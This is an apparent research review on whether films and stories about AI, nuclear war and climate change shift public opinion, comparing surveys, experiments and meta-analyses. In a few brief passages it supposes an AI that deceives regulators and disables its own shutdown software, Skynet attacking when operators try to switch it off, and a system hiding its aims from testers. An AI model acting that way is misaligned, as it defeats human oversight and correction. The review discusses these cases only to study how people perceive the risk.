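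People find it hard to back up the guess. When Bode and colleagues asked how popular culture had influenced their thinking, 42% of the Americans and 58% of the French said they didn't know. Denials aren't reliable either. Of the eight students who told Vicsek and Pinter that science fiction hadn't influenced them, seven had brought it up on their own during the interview. They may still have been right, because "like the Matrix" is a handy way to describe something even if the film never changed your mind. But Marsh and colleagues found that people can come to think they knew a story's claims all along, so viewers who learned something from a film may not realize they learned it there.

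Santos and colleagues cite a survey of 1,222 Americans by Nader and colleagues, which found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment are related to their beliefs about AI in reality. This doesn't establish cause either. Films could be shaping their beliefs about real AI, but someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will also find Skynet more believable.

### Do films make people fear the wrong thing?

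Foust complained that films frighten people for no good reason. Some people who worry about AI risk object instead that films make people fear the wrong kind of AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that people tend to imagine a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul", when real systems have no malevolence.

The danger that many AI researchers describe doesn't require anger or a robot body. A very capable system could have a badly chosen goal and harm people because they are in the way. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise its revenue, and the system finds that it can do this by deceiving regulators and disabling the software that would shut it down. A person on the lookout for an angry robot might not recognise that system as a threat, much like the defence official who assured Stuart Russell that autonomous weapons wouldn't turn into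 Skynet. Some films do come close to what these researchers worry about. In *Terminator 2*, for example, Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off.

Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Few mentioned hostile robots, though many should have if the complaint is right. Robots got 554 mentions (29%), but only 56 people (3%) mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, and 35 (2%) mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Job losses and surveillance got nearly 40 mentions each. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control.

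Short answers like these can't settle the question, because someone who typed "robots" might have been picturing the Terminator or a robot vacuum cleaner. The survey also dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so people's first associations with AI may well be different now.

Bode and colleagues' respondents, especially the Americans, wrote a lot about bad people misusing AI and about unreliable technology. The researchers suggest from this that the Terminator image may be less influential than people assume. The wording of their question weakens this argument, because they had just shown respondents four types of story about AI in war, including a machine uprising, and then asked whether these stories *overlooked* anything important. Anyone worried about an uprising had no need to mention it. When respondents chose which of the four stories had influenced them most, the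 uprising came second everywhere except Japan, behind stories in which AI makes weapons smarter and more capable. Young and Carpenter's survey supports the researchers' suggestion more convincingly. Few of its respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest how people can readily picture the Terminator yet give it little weight when explaining their views on AI. They asked students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. For the bad future, many students thought of *The Terminator* first, and they could describe machine dictatorships and civil wars in some detail. Their good futures were vague or modest, with better healthcare and robots that do the dishes.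 Only two of the 60 students considered science fiction highly realistic. Most thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Students interviewed in 2024 and 2025, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs than those interviewed three years earlier.

Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but the distinction between imagining and expecting fits the larger surveys. Films seem to have given people a picture of AI disaster that comes to mind easily but that most of them don't believe. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like a film plot, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to how negative the films were. They didn't test whether this happens often.

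The surveys also don't test the other half of the complaint, that people don't know about the danger of a capable system with the wrong goal. Respondents who worried about malfunctions came closest to this concern, but a system that competently pursues the wrong goal isn't malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. To find out whether people understand the difference, researchers would have to ask *how* they think AI might cause a disaster, as well as whether it will.

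## Does showing people a story about AI change their view of it?

Randomly assigning people to stories avoids the self-selection in surveys, but researchers have run only a handful of such experiments with stories about AI or robots. Stories about friendly robots made people more comfortable with a robot in one experiment, and gave them a clearer idea of what robots do in another. People who read short stories about AI harms reported more concern afterwards. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI fiction makes people expect a catastrophe or want regulation.

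### Introducing a robot with a story

The Telenoid is a puppet-sized, humanlike robot that relays the voice of a person somewhere else, for example to help old people keep in touch with their families. In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Mara, Appel and colleagues introduced it to 75 visitors at the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Austria. They randomly assigned each visitor to read a one-page science fiction story in which the Telenoid helps two people talk to each other, a one-page leaflet with similar information, or nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. The museum employee who operated the robot didn't know what the visitor had read.

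Afterwards, visitors rated the robot on seven-point scales:

| What visitors read first | Usefulness | Willingness to get and use one |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The leaflet made people no more willing to use the robot than reading nothing, so information alone probably doesn't explain the story's effect. Story readers scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on willingness than leaflet readers, more than twice the average effect of stories in other research. But with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. The result also depends on one story and one leaflet, and the leaflet may just have been dull. Mara suggested in IEEE Spectrum's *Would you buy a Telenoid from outer space* that researchers repeat the test with other robots.

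*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) examined the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots that look almost human make people uneasy. Visitors who had read a science fiction story found the Telenoid robot less eerie than the others did. They also found it more appealing, according to OnFiction (2015), a site about the psychology of fiction. Both sets of ratings appear to come from the same 75 visitors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. No AI was involved, since a person spoke for the robot. The experiment suggests that a story can make a strange machine less unsettling, but it provides little evidence about machines that act on their own.

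### A feature film, and a survey two weeks later

Appel, Krause and colleagues tested a whole film in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about three journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The films are about equally long and had the same IMDb rating, but only *Robot and Frank* involves robots. After excluding students who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, the researchers had 29 viewers of *Robot and Frank* and 27 of the other film.

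The students answered three sets of questions, on five-point scales, about how clear an idea they had of robots that care for old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles and view of themselves, and whether they would use one for themselves or a relative. They answered the same questions online about 16 days later.

Viewers of *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of care robots, by 1.00 points straight after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. This isn't very surprising, because one question asked whether they could name chores that a robot could do for an old person, and the film was about a robot doing such chores. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a documentary would have made a useful comparison.

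The film made no significant difference to viewers' willingness to use a robot, which was 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. This is weak evidence that the film had no effect, because an experiment with so few people has only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the typical effect of a story.

The paper puts more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robots felt that robots suited them better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives the effect of this chain:

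1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points.

This is statistically significant, but it isn't the film's whole effect. In the model, the film also raises willingness by 0.07 points through clarity alone and by 0.03 points directly. But among students with an equally clear idea of robots, those who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt that robots suited them less, which lowers willingness by 0.24 points. All four effects add up to the 0.16 points that the researchers observed.

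Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may put some people off it. That's possible, but the negative link could easily be due to chance. The bigger problem is that they randomised only the film, so people who already wanted a robot might have paid more attention to what it could do. Answers about whether robots suit you also correlated at 0.82 with answers about whether you would use one, so the two sets of questions may have measured almost the same thing.

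The two films were equally absorbing, and students who were more absorbed in *Robot and Frank* didn't respond differently from the rest. Transportation theory predicts that they would, but a sample of 56 students is too small to be strong evidence against it.

It is also unclear how far findings from a film about a likeable robot apply to *The Terminator*. Appel and colleagues say that stories in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a negative effect. They also describe a 2014 study by Rapp and colleagues, which found that people use information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from stories with everyday settings. Most research on narrative persuasion uses everyday settings, such as a shopping mall, so it may overestimate the effect of science fiction.

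### Pictures of menacing machines

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of frightening film AIs, but used only pictures. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey that Brewer's team also used to study science fiction viewers. Some people saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw real voice assistants, real robots or no picture. The researchers also randomly varied a short text that mentioned that AI might solve many of the world's problems, that it might end humanity, both or neither.

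The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, a measure that included views on banning it. On a scale from 0 to 4, support ranged from 2.22 among people shown the film villains with the warning about the end of humanity to 2.70 among those shown the voice assistants with the optimistic text. That 0.48-point gap looks large partly because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. The pictures also didn't tell a story. At most, a picture of a Terminator reminded people of a film that had been out for 36 years, long enough for them to have already formed a view of it.

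*Attitudes toward robots* (Naneva, 2021) instead varied whether people thought the robots they saw were real. People reported more positive attitudes, both toward those robots and toward robots in general, when they believed the robots were real than when they believed the same robots were fictional. Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference, but their readers were judging crime and psychiatric care. Perhaps the word "fictional" matters more for robots because it reminds people of other fictional robots.

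### One victim or many

The largest experiment on stories about AI harms, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, began as Tabi Ward's honours thesis. Ward's team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, then wrote the final versions themselves. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one version and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

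Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story was about an individual victim than when it gave statistics. The difference was small, at 0.06 on the team's measure of concern (p = 0.016). In a sample this large, that p-value implies a difference of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.11, a random reader of a victim story would be more concerned than a random reader of a statistical one about 53% of the time.

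Psychologists already knew that people tend to respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to many anonymous ones. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) pointed out that the two cases differ in several ways, any of which could explain the effect. Ward's team looked at two possible explanations: how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. Readers found the victim stories more vivid, and vividness accounted statistically for 0.04 of the 0.06 difference. Controllability accounted for almost none of it, and the remaining 0.02 could easily be chance. (A caption in the post reverses the vividness result, but the text is clear.)

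This is suggestive, but the team didn't vary vividness separately from the kind of victim. A reader who found a story alarming may have called it vivid for that reason. To rule this out, researchers would need to write vivid and dull versions of the same victim's story and assign readers to them at random.

The most compelling story was the only fictional one. It was set in a hypothetical future and was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, whereas the other stories were based on news reports. So a story about a harm can be effective even if the harm hasn't happened. However, this was only one story, and a nerve agent may be scarier than a biased camera.

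The overall rise in concern is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison group that read nothing. Participants said how concerned they were about AI, read about AI hurting people, and then answered the same question again. Some people will guess that the researchers expect a rise and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Others may give a higher answer just because the first questions got them thinking about AI. These influences should be about the same for both versions, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the experiment can't show how much of the overall rise the stories caused.

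*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of articles rather than stories. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including some about humans losing control of AI. Most read neutral explanations of the technology, while 97 read articles warning of catastrophe. The warnings shifted readers' views substantially, so one sitting can be enough to change what people say about AI. The questions about losing control were different after reading, so participants couldn't simply repeat their earlier answers or raise them by a point. But those who read the warnings could still guess what the researchers were looking for, and the articles argued their case openly.

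### What researchers haven't tested

Other experiments on views of catastrophic AI risk have also used open messages rather than stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested news-style headlines, despite the word "narratives" in its title. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. The researchers chose one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for its vivid scenario of the near future, but it is still part of an essay.

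Researchers also use invented scenarios to measure how people respond to technology in an imagined future. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes experiments of this kind, including one in which participants say whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The researchers use the scenario to ask that question, and they don't test whether it changes anyone's beliefs about real cars.

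In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian research review, Pintér (2026) concludes that science fiction about AI and robots influences the public in complex ways that depend heavily on context. Pintér also describes the work of Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded that they use science fiction as an alibi, because they can dismiss people's fears as coming from films without answering them. The lack of direct experiments makes it hard to check whether the fears do come from films.

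### An experiment that could answer the question

Suppose researchers want to know whether a story about an AI system that hides its aims from its testers makes readers think that this could really happen. They could randomly assign people to read that story, an equally gripping story without any AI in it, or an essay that argues for the same conclusion. Everyone would answer the same questions before and after. The effect of the AI story would be

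(change among its readers) − (change among readers of the other story).

In an invented example, if worry rose from 4.0 to 4.6 among readers of an AI story and from 4.0 to 4.3 among readers of a comparison story, the AI story would be responsible for 0.3 points, or half of the rise among its readers. A comparison story is better than no story because it also cancels out any effect of having just read something exciting. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* compares climate fiction with both a control story and factual climate information, and researchers could easily use the same design for AI stories.

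The comparison group should also have a task that is about as engaging as the story. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which studied views on science funding and satellite security, used an interactive AI tool to create personalised stories. The comparison group used the same tool to imagine something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Comparing the story with the essay would show whether the story form matters or whether people just respond to the information. Mara and colleagues could match their leaflet to their story fairly easily because both described the same robot. Matching is harder when the story implies an idea without stating it. Researchers could ask a separate group of readers what each text implies about real AI systems, and revise the texts until the answers are similar.

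To reduce demand effects, the researchers would have to hide what they are testing. They could advertise a study about enjoyable reading, mix the AI questions with questions on other subjects, and ask the first set of questions weeks in advance, as Green and Brock did in one of their checks. At the end, they would ask participants what they thought the study was about, then tell them its real purpose.

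The follow-up should come a few weeks later and look like an unrelated survey. Appel and colleagues emailed their students a link two weeks after the film, which probably reminded them of it. The groups can also become less comparable when people drop out or are excluded. Hou and colleagues excluded participants who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of those who read the warnings but 19% of those who read one of the neutral sets of articles. It would be safer to base the main result on everyone assigned to a text, whether or not they passed a test.

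Experiments on AI fiction should measure more than concern. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter written as if by a person in the future. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. An experiment on AI fiction should therefore also measure how likely people think a catastrophe is and which rules they would choose, and could give them money to keep or donate.

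Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. That is about 175 people per group for a difference of 0.3, a typical effect for a story compared with no story. The difference between a story and a good essay might be closer to 0.1, which would take about 1,570 people per group, or 4,700 across three groups. Participants should also read several AI stories, since one story can't represent the genre.

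## What did films and stories about nuclear war and climate change do to opinion?

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Peace activists hoped, and conservatives feared, that it would increase support for a freeze on nuclear weapons, but support stayed the same. Because there is so little research on AI fiction, studies of this film and of later films and stories about climate change are the closest evidence on how a story about an AI catastrophe might affect opinion.

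### *The Day After*

Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, reports that both sides were confident the film would have a large effect. Freeze campaigners obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. On the night of the broadcast, hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. A George Washington University poll found that support for a freeze was the same after the broadcast as before. *Time* magazine reported another poll in which viewers became more supportive of President Reagan's nuclear policy and thought nuclear war less likely.

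One reason is that support had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 already put it as high as 80%.

The film also didn't imply a particular policy. Nearly everyone agreed that a nuclear war would be horrible but disagreed about how to prevent one. ABC cut a reference to American missiles in Western Europe that supporters of nuclear deterrence considered inflammatory. Right after the broadcast, it interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. The film had depressed Reagan, but two days after the broadcast he said that people had learned nothing new from it and that the government's policies were meant to prevent such a war. A viewer could believe everything in the film and agree with either Reagan or the freeze campaign. Similarly, a film that convinces people AI is dangerous could lead some to want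 its development halted and others to want their own country to build it first.

Some viewers also saw what they expected to see. A television news programme followed two families, the Levys, who supported deterrence, and the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze. The Levys called the film propaganda, and the Bartons hoped it would shock complacent people into action. Neither family could name a specific part of the film they agreed or disagreed with. Both had already demonstrated about the issue, so they aren't typical, but they show how little a film's content can matter to people who have made up their minds.

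Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argue that the polls missed the film's effects by concentrating on government policy. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and had less faith that anything they did could help to prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

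Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted that the film would weaken people's intention to prevent a war, because it frightened them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel more helpless, but they still intended to do more to prevent a war. The survey measured only stated intentions, which people don't always act on.

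Many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the enormous publicity. That is plausible, but other events could also have affected everyone, which weakens the case that the film itself was responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a tense dispute over new missiles in West Germany that autumn. Answering a long list of questions about nuclear war could also have made people gloomier about it by the second survey. The difference in intentions between viewers and non-viewers is better evidence that the film had an effect, though people who chose to watch may already have been readier to act.

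### *The Day After Tomorrow*: more worry, less belief

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and brings on an ice age within days. Scientists consider this speed impossible, although they take a weakening of the current seriously. Researchers in three countries studied the film's audience.

The American study is the best known. Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale's climate communication programme, commissioned a national survey a week before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* was released and another three weeks after. According to *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the second survey included extra viewers to allow comparison with non-viewers. Leiserowitz's later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers,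 and that viewers were more likely to believe warming could cause a new ice age. Viewers were also more likely to say their next car would be fuel-efficient, according to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*.

Leiserowitz concludes that films can have social impact "at scale". The differences remained after adjusting for demographics and politics, but people who already worried about the climate were probably keener to see a film about it. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have had little effect on national opinion. About 10% of Americans saw it in cinemas, so concern across the country would have risen by

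0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points,

which an ordinary opinion poll would miss. Leiserowitz ran a third survey four months after the release to look for lasting effects, but the later account doesn't say what it found.

The British and German researchers questioned the same people before and after the film, so differences between viewers and non-viewers couldn't distort their results. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich. Only 5% said they had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. About 26% became more concerned, 12% became less so and 61% didn't change their answer.

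After the film, the same audience thought they were slightly *less* likely to experience climate change in their lifetime (5.32 on an eight-point scale, down from 5.55). They were also more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, though the film is about neither. Perhaps the film left them with a general unease about the environment.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) found a much larger drop in belief among 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities. Before the film, 42% called climate change "very probable"; afterwards, 26% did. Most of those who changed their minds moved to "rather probable", so few became outright sceptics. The study had no comparison group, but a climate institute ran the survey, so a demand effect would probably have pushed the answers up.

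Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers expected climate change to mean slow warming in distant places, and became less sure it would happen after the film presented it as Manhattan freezing. This explanation is speculative, but it fits what viewers said they learned, since many mentioned ocean currents or a possible ice age. It could also help to reconcile the German and American results. Americans who had seen the film were more likely to think that warming could cause an ice age, and someone can accept that while becoming less sure about climate change in general.

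The drop in belief didn't make the Germans want less action. The share who thought protecting the climate was expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62% to 71%, mostly because fewer people thought it would be cheap. This fits Sjöberg's distinction between judging a risk and worrying about it. Measuring only one of them can mislead, because the film would have seemed a success in Norwich to a researcher who asked only about concern and a failure to one who asked only about likelihood.

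Two teams checked whether these effects lasted. The German team reached 149 filmgoers by telephone about four weeks later and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. They still considered climate change less probable than they had before the film. In Norwich, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 people after a month. Some said they now recycled more, but one who had felt quite sad after the film said that "the feelings fade". Another compared it to a zombie film, which had also left them wondering for weeks how they would protect their family. These follow-ups are too small to show how long the effects last, and the people who agreed to them were probably the most interested.

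### An experiment with climate stories

In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to read one of two very different stories about climate change or, for comparison, a story by David Foster Wallace. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* describes one of the climate stories, "The Tamarisk Hunter", as speculative and dystopian.

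In Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson reports that two climate stories had about the same effect on readers. Compared with a comparison group, these readers became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations, expected more droughts, poverty and refugees, and rated the issue as a higher priority. The effects were small to medium.

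When the team tested the same people again a month later, the effects had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. A small effect may have remained, since it would be easy to miss. Schneider-Mayerson warns against concluding that all climate fiction has only a brief influence, and a novel, which takes much longer to read, might have a more lasting one. Still, this randomised test of stories about a global danger is the best reason to doubt that one short story about AI would have a lasting effect.

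Readers who choose climate fiction for themselves may also have less to learn from it. Schneider-Mayerson had earlier surveyed such readers, and Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on “The Influence of Climate Fiction” Published by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson* says the books mainly reminded already concerned people how serious the problem is. Many came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions. The actions they took depended on which ones they had heard were useful, and they may not have heard this from the novel.

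### *Don't Look Up*

*Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire about two astronomers who discover a comet heading for Earth and can't get politicians or the media to care. Its makers meant the comet to stand for climate change. The danger is obvious and easy to measure, so the film is mostly about how people respond to a warning. That makes it a closer parallel to some AI stories than a film about storms is.

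In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu report that the film's effect differed greatly by party, based on a national survey with over 2,700 responses. Democrats who watched it became 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate and independents 9% more, but Republicans became 15% less supportive. Marshall and Lu work for Potential Energy, which makes climate campaigns, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

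The figures for each party come from much smaller groups than the full sample. If each party had 200 viewers and 600 non-viewers (a guess, for illustration), chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 8 points between them. The change among Democrats would then be indistinguishable from chance, the one among independents would be borderline, and only the one among Republicans would be clear.

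Viewers may also have differed from non-viewers before the film. Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people in April and May 2022 to compare the two groups. It also examined whether the most absorbed viewers had different views on climate change. But people who already cared about the climate were probably more likely to watch the film and to be absorbed in it. Among Republicans, though, self-selection should mostly work the other way, because those most hostile to climate policy had little reason to watch a film that mocked their views. That makes a backlash more believable, although a randomised experiment would be needed to confirm it.

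### Letters from 2050

Two recent experiments used AI to write stories about the future for each participant. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried to make climate change personal for American parents. Some parents gave their child's name, age and location, chose an avatar, and received letters written as if by that child in 2050. Others received letters from a stranger. Each parent read about two futures, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. The comparison group read about them in a dry policy document.

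Letters from a stranger increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points, and letters from their own child increased it by 0.54. Neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on support for climate policy. The estimate for the stranger's letters was −0.01 on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Donations to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance.

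Parents who felt more empathy did support climate policy more, by 0.52 points for each extra point of empathy. On that basis, the stranger's letters should have raised support by

0.63 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33 points.

In the statistical model, a negative effect of 0.31 points cancels this out. Powdthavee and colleagues found a possible reason. Parents who read the letters considered the *good* future less likely than those who read the policy document, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. If the good outcome seems unlikely, there is less point in paying for it. But the team didn't plan this analysis in advance or randomise empathy, and parents who already supported climate policy may have found it easier to empathise.

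The researchers also excluded many parents by keeping only those who had read about both futures, which left 659 in the comparison group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. The parents who finished the letters were probably more interested, which should have made the letters look more effective, so the lack of an effect on policy is fairly convincing. However, the study compared the letters with a factual report, and the letters might have done better against no message at all.

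### Why did views on satellites move more than views on science?

*The As-If Machine* describes two experiments with much larger effects. Some participants wrote a story about their own life in a possible future, and an AI system suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The first experiment had 1,007 participants, and the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second had 894 participants, and the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the AI system to write about something unrelated.

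The researchers measured how close the problem felt to participants' lives and what participants thought about policy. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

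The stories made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed views on satellites far more. The researchers suggest this was because people had less settled opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Political ideology explained only 3.9% of the variation in views on science funding, but that was about six times as much as for satellites. Participants were also about twice as likely to mention their existing views when giving feedback on the science funding stories as on the satellite stories.

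The clearest support comes from within the science experiment. Among the 488 people who said they knew little about science funding, the personal story shifted policy views by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. The effect was about zero among everyone else. In the satellite experiment, people who knew less also seemed to change their views more, but the evidence was weaker.

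The difference between the two subjects has other possible explanations. The researchers rewrote the policy questions after the first experiment because the answers had barely moved. One original question asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and imagining a future wait for a doctor gives people little reason to change their answer. The new questions asked about priorities, spending and voting. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including how closely the questions matched the stories, and found little support for them. But they compared only two subjects, which differ in many ways, so they can't be sure that settled opinion explains the difference.

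*Impact of Films*, a research review, describes a similar pattern. Oliver Stone's *JFK* influenced viewers' beliefs about what caused the Kennedy assassination but generally did not change their political beliefs. People may be able to change their minds about one event without rethinking much else.

Some participants complained that the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where views moved most, so an implausible story can still be persuasive. Other participants became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, and these effects may have faded within a month, as those of the climate stories did.

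### What carries over to AI?

Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for AI regulation is already strong, so a film could easily leave it unchanged, as *The Day After* did with support for a nuclear freeze. People's estimates of the risk seem easier to change. They rose sharply at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, although that audience had chosen to attend and heard an explicit argument. Few people are likely to have firm views on narrower questions, such as whether an AI system could deceive its safety testers or who should be allowed to inspect it. If *The As-If Machine* is right, stories should have the most influence on these questions.

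People are also more familiar with some AI risks than others. Nearly everyone can picture a robot uprising, so another film about one would add little. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal is much less familiar, and a film could teach people about it. *The Day After Tomorrow* did something like this with a fairly technical point. After the film, 83% of the Norwich audience could say that fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic had caused the sudden change in climate.

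The German audience learned about ocean currents from the film but became less sure that climate change was coming. A film about AI could likewise make viewers doubt a real danger if it ties that danger to an absurd plot. The risk may be greater for AI, because the Germans had already seen years of news reports that climate change was real, and over 90% of them thought it was at least rather probable before they saw the film. Many people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, so their belief has less room to fall, but they also have less reason to separate the danger from the film's version of it.

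Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons existed and had destroyed two cities, so the film only had to show them what a war would be like. A film about AI takeover also has to convince people that a takeover could happen. Studies of nuclear films therefore provide little evidence about whether fiction can make people believe in a danger they had dismissed.

News coverage can spread a film's influence well beyond its audience, as it may have done in 1983. A film's effect on people's curiosity seems to be brief, however. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that visits to websites about global warming were higher than usual from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. Constant news coverage of AI could make a story's message last longer by repeating it, but none of these studies tested that. The effects of the climate stories faded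 even though their readers presumably kept seeing news about climate change.

More news should also make opinions more settled, if the explanation for the satellite result is correct. A film about AI deception might then have its largest effect while most people have barely heard of the idea. Politics could settle opinions sooner. If AI policy comes to divide the parties as climate policy does, a film that one party's supporters take as a warning could push the other party's supporters in the opposite direction, as *Don't Look Up* seems to have done.

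## Does a story persuade better than an open argument?

Stories tend to influence people's attitudes and intentions slightly more than plain factual messages on the same subject do, and to influence their beliefs about as much. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from health campaigns. Researchers have also tested open arguments about AI risk, some of which barely changed people's views. No published study seems to have compared an AI story with an argument of the same length and content.

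### The choice of comparison group

Braddock and Dillard found that stories shift beliefs by about 0.35 standard deviations and attitudes by about 0.39. The comparison groups weren't necessarily reading arguments, so these figures don't show that stories persuade better than arguments. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, point out that earlier meta-analyses, including Braddock and Dillard's, accepted studies in which the comparison group got no message or an unrelated one, or in which the same people answered questions before and after a story. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for films and broadcasts, but also in comparison with no message or a placebo.

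Two other meta-analyses are stricter. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 health studies with 9,330 people. It compared stories only with messages that had no story, usually facts or arguments about a health risk, and excluded groups that got no message. Stories were more persuasive by r = 0.063 (d ≈ 0.13), so a random person who got the story would score higher than one who got the other message about 54% of the time.

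Oschatz and Marker made the same kind of comparison across 14 studies, all of which included a later follow-up. Immediately after the message, stories were more persuasive by d = 0.14. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect, but the two meta-analyses probably share several studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The strict and loose comparisons fit together once we allow for the fact that arguments also persuade people:

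(story − nothing) = (story − argument) + (argument − nothing).

Subtracting Oschatz and Marker's figures from Braddock and Dillard's gives a rough estimate of the effect of an argument by itself. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Story, mixed comparison groups (Braddock and Dillard) | Story minus argument (Oschatz and Marker) | Implied effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
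| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
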